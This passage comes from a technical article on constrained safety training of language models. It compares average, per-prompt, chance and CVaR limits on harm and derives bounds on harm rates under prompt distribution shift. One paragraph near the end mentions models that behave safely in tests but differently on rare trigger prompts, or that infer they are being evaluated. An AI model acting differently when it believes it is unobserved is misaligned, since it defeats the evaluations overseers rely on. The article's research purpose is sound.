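Limiting the harm rate instead of the average cost prevents this kind of offsetting, because a safe response counts as zero and cannot cancel a harmful one. But a harm rate is still an average over prompts. Suppose one group of users sends a fraction f of all prompts and has harm rate h_g, while the overall rate is h. The group alone contributes f · h_g to the overall rate, so

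h_g ≤ h / f.

If the overall harm rate is 0.5%, a group that sends 1% of the prompts could have a harm rate of 50%. A test with no harmful responses to 4,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.058% on the overall rate, but a group that sends one prompt in 2,000 (0.05%) could still get a harmful response every time.

If expected cost has a floor of −B, a group that sends a fraction f of the prompts can have an average cost as high as (mean cost + B)/f − B, where the mean is over all prompts. For example, with a floor of −20 and a mean of −12.5, a group that sends a quarter of the prompts could have an average cost of +10.

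*Everywhere Learning* points out that several average constraints together can hide more than a single one can. For example, a developer might require the average privacy cost and the average violence cost to be at most zero. Half the users get responses with a privacy cost of −10 and a violence cost of +5, and the other half get the reverse. Both averages are −2.5, so both constraints are met, but no user gets responses that meet both limits.

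### Penalising only unsafe responses

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, raises the floor all the way to zero. It replaces each cost with its positive part, max(c(x, y), 0), and requires

E[max(c(x, y), 0)] = 0.

A quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero (almost) everywhere, so requiring a zero average is equivalent to critical safety. In the two-prompt example, the −10 now counts as 0 and the average is 2.5, which violates the constraint. During training, the algorithm considers only helpfulness for responses with a cost of zero or less. For the others, it balances helpfulness against cost with a penalty weight λ.

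The stricter requirement changes the optimisation. Standard multiplier methods rely on Slater's condition, which fails here because no model can meet this limit with a margin. Peng and colleagues therefore use a penalty weight that can only rise:

λ′ = λ + α · E[max(c(x, y), 0)].

Training can't rule out a harmful response, so the average never quite reaches zero and λ would grow forever. Peng and colleagues therefore cap λ, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. With this cap, the method no longer guarantees critical safety even on the training prompts, and they describe finding a critically safe model as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". RePO didn't make the model less helpful in their tests. Its Alpaca model scored higher on their reward model than Safe RLHF's did.

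The average of the positive part is still more informative than the ordinary mean. If it is 0.5, at most 5% of responses can have a cost of 10 or more, regardless of the floor on cost.

### Limiting how often harm occurs

A chance constraint limits the probability that cost exceeds a threshold τ:

P(cost > τ) ≤ α.

This constraint allows violations on a share α of cases and doesn't limit their severity. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) apply the idea to a different stage of training, when a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model for a new task and may undo some of its safety. They take 5,000 prompts, each with a stored safe answer, and measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of that answer. Their constraint allows a drop of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts.

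Gradient methods can't use a count of violations, because the count changes in jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each example's contribution with max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), where Δ is the drop and β a constant. This is at least 1 whenever Δ exceeds τ, so its average can't be smaller than the share of violations. With their settings of β = 10 and τ = 0.1, it simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0), so the constraint requires the average of max(Δ, 0) to be at most 0.005. RePO's constraint has the same form, but with a limit of zero. The 5% limit on violations follows from Markov's inequality.

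At each step, the algorithm follows the ordinary fine-tuning direction if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, but training estimates them from small batches. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful prompts with harmful answers. They used a classifier to judge responses to 700 new harmful prompts. The table gives their results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Before" refers to the safety-trained model, and the results after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

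| Model | Harm rate before | Harm rate after, no constraint | Harm rate after, constrained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, no constraint | Accuracy after, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept the harm rate close to its starting level for all three models. However, the smaller Qwen model reached less than half the accuracy with the constraint that it reached with unconstrained fine-tuning. The loss was much smaller on two text-classification tasks, where the constraint lowered accuracy by at most about five points.

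However, the constraint is relative to the starting model, which still gave harmful responses to between 35% and 79% of the test prompts. The initial safety training had raised the harm rate from 43% to 55% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55% to 79% for Llama. The worst responses also got somewhat worse in some cases. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.78 to 0.86 after constrained fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 0.95 without the constraint. One possible reason is that the constraint covers stored safe answers, not the responses the model writes itself. Entesari and Fazlyab leave for future work a version that scores the model's own responses.

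### A separate limit for every prompt

Hounie and colleagues set limits on the probability that the model refuses. For every unsafe prompt x_u and every safe prompt x_h, they require

P(refusal | x_u) ≥ ε_U and P(refusal | x_h) ≤ ε_H.

The upper limit for safe prompts prevents the model from meeting the constraint by refusing everything. Subject to these limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Each example's multiplier rises while the model violates that example's limit, so refusing one prompt very reliably can't offset a failure on another. The limits apply to every prompt but not to every response. If ε_U were 0.9, for example, the model could still respond to an unsafe prompt with something other than a refusal 10% of the time.

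The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and about 12,000 safety examples from *BeaverTails*. On test data, the average constraint value in the worst 5% of cases was 0.09 with pointwise constraints and 0.31 with an average constraint. The pointwise model refused all held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of helpfulness, fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average constraint or the other baselines lowered the win rate by 9%.

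Hounie and colleagues also used a cost model to score responses to a second set of test prompts. They measured how far each model had drifted from the reference model on ordinary instructions. A smaller number means the model kept more of its original behaviour.

| Training method | Responses scored harmless | Drift from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 71% | 1.9 |
| Average constraint, ε = −0.32 | 53% | 0.37 |
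| Average constraint, ε = −0.24 | 78% | 5 |
| Pointwise constraints | 96% | 0.2 |
| Pointwise, relaxed (β = 20) | 77% | 0.12 |
| Pointwise, relaxed further (β = 10) | 60% | 0.087 |

The pointwise model was safer and closer to the reference than either average-constrained model, although the 78% figure had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs. The last two rows show a version for cases where the limits are too strict. It lets training loosen the limit on individual examples, with a penalty set by β. A smaller penalty gave less drift but more harmful responses.

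Tightening the average limit did not achieve the same result when Hounie and colleagues tested it on a task in which a model ranks search results. With the average constraint, the model met the requirement by a wide margin on easy examples and failed badly on hard ones. A tighter limit did not improve the hard ones, and the largest violations remained.

Pointwise constraints, despite their name, do not guarantee that a model will meet the limit on every new prompt. *Every Sample Counts* reports good results on test data but leaves finite-sample bounds open. *Everywhere Learning* aims for a model that meets the constraint on a share 1 − ε of new examples and performs nearly as well as the best fully compliant model. Uniform convergence is not enough to reach this goal at a predictable rate. Handling a rare kind of prompt safely may greatly reduce performance, and if the sample contains no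 such prompts, the trained model will look better than any model that really meets the constraint. The paper therefore caps the multipliers, which improves generalisation but amounts to relaxing the limit on a few of the hardest examples.

### Limiting the worst cases

Hounie and colleagues object that chance constraints treat small and large violations alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of 100 attempts at a task, of which 90 cost 0 and 10 cost 100. The mean cost is 10, but CVaR with α = 0.1 is 100.

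*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives a standard formula that is easier to optimise. With α as the worst fraction, it reads

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + E[max(cost − η, 0)] / α }.

The best η is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. Setting η to zero gives RePO's average divided by α, so keeping that average small also limits CVaR.

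If CVaR_α is at most zero, no more than a fraction α of responses can have a cost above zero. The average cost for any group that sends at least a fraction α of the prompts also can't exceed CVaR_α, even if the developer never identified that group. This bound makes CVaR useful when the mix of prompts changes. Developers can also apply the idea to helpfulness. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses instead of all responses.

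It may be hard to keep CVaR within a limit, though. Tetteh and Fleming studied simulated robots with a cost budget of 25 per attempt. On one navigation task, a standard algorithm had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst 10% of attempts averaged 139. They tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including two based on CVaR. As the penalties increased, the robots almost stopped making progress on the task, while the worst 10% still averaged more than about 130. Results were much better on tasks where the robot had to run below a speed limit. Several methods kept the worst 10% within budget without losing performance, and in single runs, lowering the limit on average cost was enough.

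Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst cases are controllable when a policy can often be both safe and successful. Control worked only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so they can't tell whether this or some other difference between the tasks explains the results. If their explanation carries over to language models, a CVaR limit should reduce helpfulness only a little when most risky prompts have a response that is both safe and useful, but a lot when refusal is the only safe option.

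### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, by Chittepu and colleagues, proposes Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the new model's costs with those of a reference model. RAD aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every threshold t, the new model should be no more likely than the reference to produce a cost above t. Equivalently, every quantile of the new model's cost distribution should be at or below the same quantile for the reference. The mean, CVaR and many other risk measures would then be no higher than the reference's.

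The constraint that RAD optimises is weaker. Let Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) be the costs at quantile q. RAD requires

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

which adds up the improvements and ignores any quantiles that got worse. Suppose every response from the reference costs 0, while half of the new model's responses cost −30 and half cost +5. The integral is 15, which satisfies the value κ = 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although half of the responses have become unsafe. In fact, any model that lowers the mean cost by κ satisfies this constraint. They acknowledge that it does not certify dominance by itself, and their guarantee of lower risk applies in full only if no quantile gets worse. They report that such deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training.

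Even full dominance can let responses to individual prompts become less safe, because it compares costs pooled over all prompts. If the reference model's costs on two prompts are −10 and +5 and the new model's are +4 and −11, the new model dominates, yet the response to the first prompt has gone from safe to unsafe. Dominance also only requires the new model to be at least as safe overall as the reference. The reference model in the paper was safe on 55% of test prompts, so a model that dominated it could still be unsafe on 45%.

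RAD can put more weight on high-cost quantiles, and one such weighting corresponds to CVaR. The extra weight made the CVaR version and two others less helpful than Safe RLHF in head-to-head comparisons, while the remaining versions were about equal to it.

### The case for averages

Averages are much easier to measure than the stricter quantities. A test on a few thousand fresh prompts gives a usable upper bound on the mean, and HC-RLHF, from Chittepu and colleagues, includes such a test in training. With 4,000 responses, an estimate of CVaR for the worst 1% depends on only 40 of them. Limits on individual prompts are even harder to check. A developer needs about 2,300 responses to a single prompt, all harmless, to show with 90% confidence that the chance of a harmful response to it is below 0.1%. Doing this for the 5,318 prompts in Safe RLHF's first round would take about 12 million responses.

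A limit on the average is also easier to optimise, because a model can usually meet it with a margin, as the standard multiplier methods require. A limit on every possible response leaves no such margin and may be impossible to meet in training. It can instead be enforced while the model is writing. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) treats generating each response as a constrained decision process and aims for safety with probability approaching one. This avoids relying on a fixed set of training prompts, but it adds computation to every response, and a harmful response can still get through if the cost signal scores it as safe.

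Pointwise training also covers only the prompts in the sample. The model may still violate its limit on a small share of new prompts, and because that share is an average over P, all of the violations can fall in a rare group.

A developer can also limit the average for each group that matters, such as each language or category of harm. This prevents a low average in one group from offsetting a high average in another. Ordinary held-out tests still apply, but each group needs enough prompts. Suppose a developer divides 4,000 test prompts equally among ten groups and finds no harmful responses. The developer can test each group at δ = 0.01 so that all ten bounds hold at once with 90% confidence. The upper bound for each group is then about 1.1%, roughly 20 times the 0.058% for the whole set. The method also can't protect a group that the developer didn't think to define.

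## How far a bound carries over when the prompts change

Now let P and Q differ. Fix the model and the judge, and write h(x) for the chance that the judge marks the model's response to prompt x as harmful. The harm rate under P, H(P), is the average of h(x) over prompts from P, and H(Q) is the average over prompts from Q. A held-out test gives an upper bound on H(P). To turn it into a bound on H(Q), a developer has to know or assume something about how far Q is from P.

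### When only the prompts change

Under covariate shift, as Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) define it in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. In many applications, this assumption may be false. For example, a scan that indicates one disease in one hospital may indicate another elsewhere. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the most common mistake is naming a type of shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable actually is. The assumption holds automatically for a fixed language model and a fixed harm criterion.

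The assumption that h stays fixed fails when something besides the prompt changes. If a company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) or connects the model to a web browser, the same question can lead to a different response. A developer can make h fixed again by counting the whole input as x, including the system prompt, earlier turns and any text that a tool returns, but Q then contains inputs unlike any in training. Safe RLHF used single-turn prompts, so every input with an earlier turn lies outside the support of P. Conversations and tools also make Q depend on the model, since a user's second message responds to the model's first answer. Two models on the same service can therefore receive inputs from different distributions.

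A model update changes h itself. So does a new standard of harm, for example when a developer adds a category to its content rules. Redefining x doesn't help in these cases. If H_new is the harm rate with the new model or standard, the total change is

H_new(Q) − H(P) = [H(Q) − H(P)] + [H_new(Q) − H(Q)].

*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also separates the two kinds of change, and its term for the second kind is zero under covariate shift. The bounds below cover only the first bracket, so the second needs separate evidence. For example, if an update changes the verdict on at most 2% of the responses to prompts from Q, the second bracket adds at most 2 percentage points.

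### Why a shift can raise or lower harm

Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times more probable prompt x is under Q than under P. If P can produce every prompt in Q, then

H(Q) = Σ Q(x) h(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) h(x) = E_P[w · h],

where E_P is an average over prompts from P. The average of w under P is 1, so subtracting H(P) leaves a covariance:

H(Q) − H(P) = Cov_P(w, h).

Harm rises if the prompts that become more common tend to be ones the model handles badly, and falls if they tend to be ones it handles well. Even a large change in topics has no effect on harm if it is unrelated to h.

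Constrained training often uses far more dangerous prompts than ordinary users send, which should make the covariance negative. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 5% on hostile prompts and 0.01% on ordinary ones. With 73% hostile prompts, about the safety-related share in Safe RLHF's third round, the overall rate is

0.73 × 5% + 0.27 × 0.01% ≈ 3.65%.

With 1% hostile prompts it is about 0.06%, roughly 60 times lower, although the model is the same. *Beyond $\mathcal{H}$-Divergence* (2020) discusses such cases as easy transfer, where the new distribution is easier than the original.

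The calculation assumes that the rate within each group stays the same. On that assumption, a service with only hostile users would have a rate of 5%. When hostile prompts are 1% of traffic, a change in their rate has little effect on the total, which would reach only 1.01% even if the model failed on every one. A change in the rate on ordinary prompts matters much more. If users asked about topics missing from the training set, such as drug doses or legal disputes, and the harm rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0.01% to 4%, the total would be about 4%, which is above the training figure.

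### A limit on the density ratio

Suppose no prompt is more than W times as probable under Q as under P. Since h(x) is never negative, replacing w(x) by W in the sum can only increase it, so

H(Q) ≤ W · H(P).

With a harm rate of 0.1% and W = 100, the harm rate under Q can be as high as 10%. This bound is tight, because the rate is exactly 10% if the model always fails on one prompt in 1,000, never fails on the others, and the prompts it fails on become 100 times as common. If a test of 4,000 prompts finds no harmful responses, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.058%. That result becomes uninformative once W reaches about 1,700, because the bound under Q is then about 100%.

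Cost scores can be negative, so the inequality needs a floor. If no cost is below −B, then cost plus B is never negative, and

C(Q) ≤ W · (C(P) + B) − B.

For a mean of −12.5 and a floor of −20, the bound stays at or below zero only while W is at most 20/7.5, or about 2.7. A modest change in the mix of prompts can push W above that limit.

W can be very large when it is calculated over individual prompts. If each token of a 135-token message is 5% more probable under Q, the ratio for the whole message is 1.05¹³⁵, or about 725, even though the two populations write in almost the same way. A developer can avoid this by comparing groups of prompts, such as topics, instead of exact wordings. In the example above, ordinary prompts rise from 27% to 99% of the total, a ratio of 3.7, and hostile ones become rarer. This approach assumes that the harm rate within each group is the same under P and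 Q. Estimating the ratios from data is a separate problem.

### Total variation

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of prompts. It is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they have no prompts in common. If every prompt's expected cost lies between a and b, then

|C(Q) − C(P)| ≤ (b − a) · TV.

Turning P into Q means moving a share TV of the probability from some prompts to others, which changes the expected cost by at most (b − a) × TV. If the mean cost under P is −12.5 and costs range from −20 to 20, the expected cost under Q stays at or below zero as long as TV is at most 12.5/40 = 0.3125.

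Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the exact worst case. If TV can be at most r, the highest possible mean is

r · (maximum cost) + (1 − r) · CVaR₁₋ᵣ,

where CVaR₁₋ᵣ is the average over the costliest share 1 − r of prompts under P. The worst shift removes the cheapest share r and replaces it with copies of the costliest prompt. How much this hurts depends on how the costs are spread. Suppose 81.25% of prompts cost −20 and the rest cost +20, for a mean of −12.5. Moving 31.25% of the probability from the first group to the second gives a mean of exactly zero, so the limit of 0.3125 can't be raised for this model. If every prompt in P costs −12.5, the distance can reach about 0.385 before the mean becomes positive.

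For harm rates, the range is 1 and the bound is H(Q) ≤ H(P) + TV. This bound is loose when harm is rare, because a TV distance of 0.01 allows a rate of 0.1% to rise elevenfold to 1.1%. In the hostile-prompt example, TV is 0.72, so the bound allows a harm rate of up to 76%. The actual rate fell to 0.06%.

### Chi-squared and Hellinger distances

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under P:

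χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²].

The covariance formula and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then give

|H(Q) − H(P)| ≤ √(χ² · Var_P(h)).

The variance of h is at most H(P)(1 − H(P)), so a developer who knows only the harm rate can still use the bound. The bound allows a few prompts to have very large ratios, as long as they are rare enough to keep the average squared deviation small.

None of these three measures is always best. The table shows three invented shifts for a model with a harm rate of 0.1% under P. In the first, half of the prompts become twice as common and the rest disappear. In the second, a group that makes up one prompt in 10,000 becomes 100 times as common, and all others become slightly rarer. The third combines the two, so the rare group becomes 100 times as common and half of the remaining prompts disappear.

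| Shift | Highest possible harm rate | Density-ratio bound | TV bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prompts double | 0.2% | 0.2% | 50.1% | 3.3% |
| Rare group grows 100-fold | 1.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Both | 1.2% | 10% | 50.1% | 4.5% |

The density-ratio bound works well when all the ratios are moderate, and the total variation bound works well when the shift moves little probability. The chi-squared bound is the best of the three for the combined shift, but it is still almost four times too high.

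*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) derives a related bound from the Hellinger distance between P and Q and the mean and variance of the loss under P. This distance also runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when P and Q share no prompts. The bound holds only if the loss has a known maximum and the distance is not too large. If the harm rate under P is 0.1% and the distance is 0.1, the bound on the harm rate under Q is about 3%. *C-RAG* (2024) applies the bound to language models that retrieve documents before they answer.

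### Total variation in conformal risk control

Some guarantees concern a filter or another adjustable setting instead of the model itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose such a setting from n calibration examples. Suppose λ is the strictness of a filter that blocks responses, and the loss is 1 when a harmful response gets through and 0 otherwise. Raising λ must never increase the loss, and the strictest setting must be acceptable. The method picks the smallest λ for which

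(n · average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. On a new example from the same distribution, the expected loss is then at most α.

For a new example from a different distribution, the general result adds B times the sum of n total variation distances to the bound, one between each calibration example's distribution and the new example's. If all 4,000 calibration prompts come from P and the loss lies between 0 and 1, a distance of only 0.00025 adds 4,000 × 0.00025 = 1, which makes the bound useless. A single distance is enough when the calibration prompts and the new prompt are independent and the loss lies between 0 and B. The chosen λ is then independent of the new prompt, so the ordinary total variation bound applies to the filter with λ fixed and gives α + B · TV. With α = 1%, B = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the expected loss is at most 11%.

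Angelopoulos and colleagues can restore the original target α under covariate shift if the density ratio is known. They weight each calibration loss by its ratio and choose λ separately for each new prompt x:

(Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w(x) · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w(x)) ≤ α.

A prompt that is far more common under Q than under P gets a stricter filter. With 4,000 calibration prompts whose ratios average 1, a target of 1% and B = 1, no setting passes once w(x) exceeds about 40. The method then uses the strictest setting, which for a filter might mean blocking the response.

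### CVaR as a limit over many distributions

The bounds so far start from an average under P and allow for the worst. A developer can instead measure, and constrain, the worst case over a whole family of distributions. CVaR does this. Besides the minimisation formula that training uses, it has a dual form:

CVaR_α = max over w of E_P[w · c̄], with 0 ≤ w(x) ≤ 1/α and E_P[w] = 1.

Each permitted w is the density ratio of some distribution Q, and the expression inside the maximum is C(Q), so CVaR is the highest expected cost under any Q that makes no prompt more than 1/α times as common. Because the total weight is fixed, the average is highest when w gives the maximum weight 1/α to the highest-cost fraction α of prompts and zero to the rest. The weighted average then equals the average cost over that fraction, which is CVaR.

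If CVaR₀.₁, the average cost over the worst 10% of prompts, is at most zero, expected cost stays at or below zero under any reweighting that makes no prompt more than ten times as common. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes the same quantity as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. *DORO* (2021) shows that the worst case over a chi-squared ball can also give an upper bound for subpopulations.

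*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) derives that when costs are never negative, CVaR_α lies between the mean and the mean divided by α. The upper end is the density-ratio bound with W = 1/α. CVaR is closer to the upper end when the harm is concentrated in fewer prompts. For example, two models both have a harm rate of 0.1% if one always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the other fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt. If prompts can become up to 100 times as common, the first model's rate can rise to 10%, while the second's stays at 0.1%. CVaR over prompts is therefore higher for the first model, even though both have the same average.

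That comparison depends on averaging each prompt's responses before computing CVaR. If a developer pools individual responses instead, both models have a CVaR₀.₀₁ of 10%, because CVaR then also gives extra weight to unlucky samples. A limit on the pooled version still protects against a change of prompts, since reweighting prompts is one way of reweighting responses. But it is stricter than necessary, and meeting it may make the model less helpful. Averaging by prompt requires sampling several responses to each prompt.

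Often only part of the traffic changes. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that if a share ε of the distribution can be reweighted and the rest stays as it was, the worst mean is

(1 − ε) · mean + ε · CVaR_α.

If the mean is −12.5 and CVaR₀.₁ is +5, changing 20% of the traffic can raise the mean to at most −9. The mean can't exceed zero until about 71% of the traffic has changed. A developer who can't bring CVaR below zero may therefore still be able to defend a claim that the mean stays below zero when a limited share of the traffic changes.

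A tenfold limit can be too small for the rarest prompts. If a type of request made up 0.05% of the training prompts but makes up 5% of a service's traffic, it has become 100 times as common. To cover that shift, the constraint would have to hold on average over the worst 1% of training prompts, which is about 53 prompts in Safe RLHF's first round.

### Dominance over a reference model

Chittepu and colleagues suggest that comparing whole cost distributions may control failures outside the training distribution that can't be seen in an average. But even full dominance under P need not hold when the prompt distribution changes, because dominance doesn't depend on which prompts produced which costs.

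The earlier example with two prompts shows how easily the order can reverse. The reference model's costs were −10 on the first prompt and +5 on the second, and the new model, with +4 and −11, dominated it when both prompts were equally common. If 90% of users send the first prompt, it becomes only 1.8 times as common, but the reference model's mean cost is now −8.5 and the new model's is +2.5.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Dominance implies that the new model's CVaR is no higher than the reference's, and CVaR is a worst case over reweightings, so the new model's worst result over all shifts up to a given factor is no worse than the reference model's. In the example, with ratios up to 1.8, the worst results are +2.5 for the new model and +3.5 for the reference. These occur under different distributions, so the new model can still be much worse than the reference on the distribution that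 users actually produce. The ordering holds under every reweighting only if the new model dominates on each prompt separately.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested their models on HarmBench, a set of adversarially written harmful prompts that they had not used for training or model selection. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The unweighted version of their method won 38.0% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 39.8%. Versions that put more weight on high costs mostly did somewhat better. One with exponential weights won 28.0% and lost 19.9%, and the CVaR version won 28.6% and lost 24.9%. The results varied by several percentage points across three training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

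The comparison with the reference model is more relevant to reversals. The unweighted version lost to the reference model on 25.1% of the prompts, and Safe RLHF lost on 11.5%. Some of those losses come from chance in sampling and judging, and the constraint the method optimises is weaker than dominance. But the result does not suggest that aiming for dominance over the reference protects individual prompts better than limiting the average.

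### Prompts that P never produces

If Q contains a prompt that P never produces, the density ratio at that prompt is infinite, and so are the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences. CVaR under P gives no protection, since every reweighting of P leaves such a prompt with probability zero. The total variation bound stays finite, but only because it assumes the maximum cost wherever Q adds probability. Kuhn and colleagues note that the worst case can be lower if Q has to stay within P's support, because the maximum in their formula is then taken only over prompts that P can produce.

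The difficulty isn't a weakness of particular formulas. Consider two models that behave identically on every prompt in P, with a harm rate of 0.1%. Let P contain only single-turn prompts. On prompts with an earlier turn, model A never gives a harmful response and model B always does. If 40% of the prompts in Q have an earlier turn and the others have the same distribution as P, the harm rates are

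model A: 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 0% = 0.06%

model B: 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 100% = 40.06%.

Both models give the same results on the training constraint, a held-out test of any size, CVaR and a separate limit for each prompt, as long as all of these use prompts from P. Any estimate of H(Q) based on such data is therefore the same for both models and wrong by at least 20 percentage points for one of them. Zhao proves the general version for classifiers, using two problems that have the same answers on everything the training distribution covers and opposite answers elsewhere.

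Prompts that are merely very rare under P cause nearly the same trouble. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a safe and an unsafe model that differ only on a set of trigger prompts, with probability ε in testing and δ in use. One of the paper's examples is a benchmark with almost no toxic language and a group of users who write mostly in it. If the models' harm rates on the triggers differ by 100 percentage points, any estimate based on m test prompts has an expected error of at least

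(δ/4) · (1 − ε)^m

for one of the two models. With 4,000 test prompts, triggers at one in 24,000 and δ = 40%, that is about 8.5 percentage points. To have a 90% chance of seeing even one trigger, the developer would need about 55,000 prompts. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) adds that a model may be able to infer that it is being evaluated. The trigger could then be any sign of real use, which a test would lack by construction.

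Model B is a logical possibility, and training may rarely produce anything like it. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests in single turns often refuses them later in a conversation too. To rely on this, a developer has to assume that behaviour on one kind of prompt is informative about another. A bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao presents, makes the assumption explicit for yes-or-no classifiers. Treat the model as a classifier that decides whether to refuse. Then

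error under Q ≤ error under P + d/2 + λ*.

The quantity d is twice the largest gap between how often two classifiers in a chosen class disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The last term, λ*, is the smallest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in the class achieves. Suppose models A and B differ only on prompts with an earlier turn, where A refuses and B complies. They disagree on none of P and 40% of Q, so a class that contains both has a d/2 of at least 0.4, and the bound is no better than total variation. A developer who could show that training never produces models like B could use a smaller class and get a tighter bound, but calculating λ* would still require knowing the correct decisions for prompts from Q.

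Another way to express similarity is through a distance between prompts. Suppose that moving from any prompt to another changes expected cost by at most L times the distance between them (a Lipschitz condition). Let D be the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q. Then

|C(Q) − C(P)| ≤ L · D.

If L is 5 cost points per unit of distance and D is 0.5, expected cost changes by at most 2.5 points. The bound holds even if P and Q have no prompts in common. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani et al., 2026) uses this bound to help predict how replacing a model will affect performance.

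L and D are both hard to obtain. Anjidani and colleagues call the true L computationally intractable. They replace it with a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the model's measured sensitivity on held-out examples, and their guarantee applies only if that figure is at least as large as L. It may be smaller, because the model could be much more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. The sampling error in D also shrinks very slowly when prompts have many features. With 20 features, halving the bound on this error takes about a million times as many prompts.

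Language models can also change their behaviour abruptly between prompts that people consider similar. Beaver-v1 refused to judge people by race when asked directly, but wrote a program that did so. Suppose it always refuses the first request and always fulfils the second, and the two are 0.2 apart on the chosen measure. The harm rate then rises from 0 to 1 between them, so L must be at least 1/0.2 = 5. Even with L = 5, a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 between P and Q would allow the harm rate to rise by 100 percentage points, so the bound would not rule out any harm rate.

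## Measuring the change and testing the model again

The bounds above require the developer to assume a limit on how far Q is from P. Once a service is running, the developer can collect prompts from Q and measure the difference instead. If people or a trusted judge can also label the model's responses to those prompts, an ordinary held-out test on Q is enough, and P no longer matters. Reweighting old test results is useful when new prompts are easy to collect but labeling the responses is expensive.

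### Reweighting old test results

Suppose a developer has labelled responses to n prompts from P, with yᵢ = 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Weighting each by its density ratio wᵢ gives an estimate of the harm rate under Q:

Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

To estimate the weights, developers usually train a second classifier to guess whether a prompt came from P or from Q. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives a prompt an 80% probability of coming from Q, the prompt's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This step doesn't require harm labels.

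Large weights make the estimate depend on a few prompts. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If ten prompts all have a weight of 1, n_eff is 10. If nine have a weight of 0.5 and one has 5.5, the weights still add up to 10, but n_eff is 100/32.5, or about 3. For large samples, n_eff is roughly n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between P and Q.

If 40 of 4,000 test prompts are about drug doses, but such prompts make up half of Q, then each of the 40 has a weight of 50, each of the others has a weight of about 0.5, and n_eff is about 158. Capping the weights at 10 would raise n_eff to about 1,150, but the estimate would then be for a service where 17% of prompts are about drug doses instead of half. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise says that large ratios may require larger samples, and that truncating them reduces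 variability but generally adds bias.

### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses reweighting to derive a guarantee for language models. The method is mainly for choosing a system prompt. For each candidate prompt, it computes a high-confidence upper bound on a measure of loss, such as the mean, a quantile or CVaR, and keeps the candidates whose bound is below a limit.

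One experiment compared 20 system prompts for an 11-billion-parameter chatbot, using 3,500 user messages. It required 92.5% of responses to have a toxicity score of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. The system prompt with the best helpfulness score failed this requirement on test data, but the most helpful one that passed the bound met it. A second experiment bounded the average error rate of a code-writing model, and a third bounded how unequal summaries of patients' questions were in quality. All three experiments assumed that P and Q were equal.

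For covariate shift, the developer needs scored examples from P and unscored prompts from Q. The procedure has four steps:

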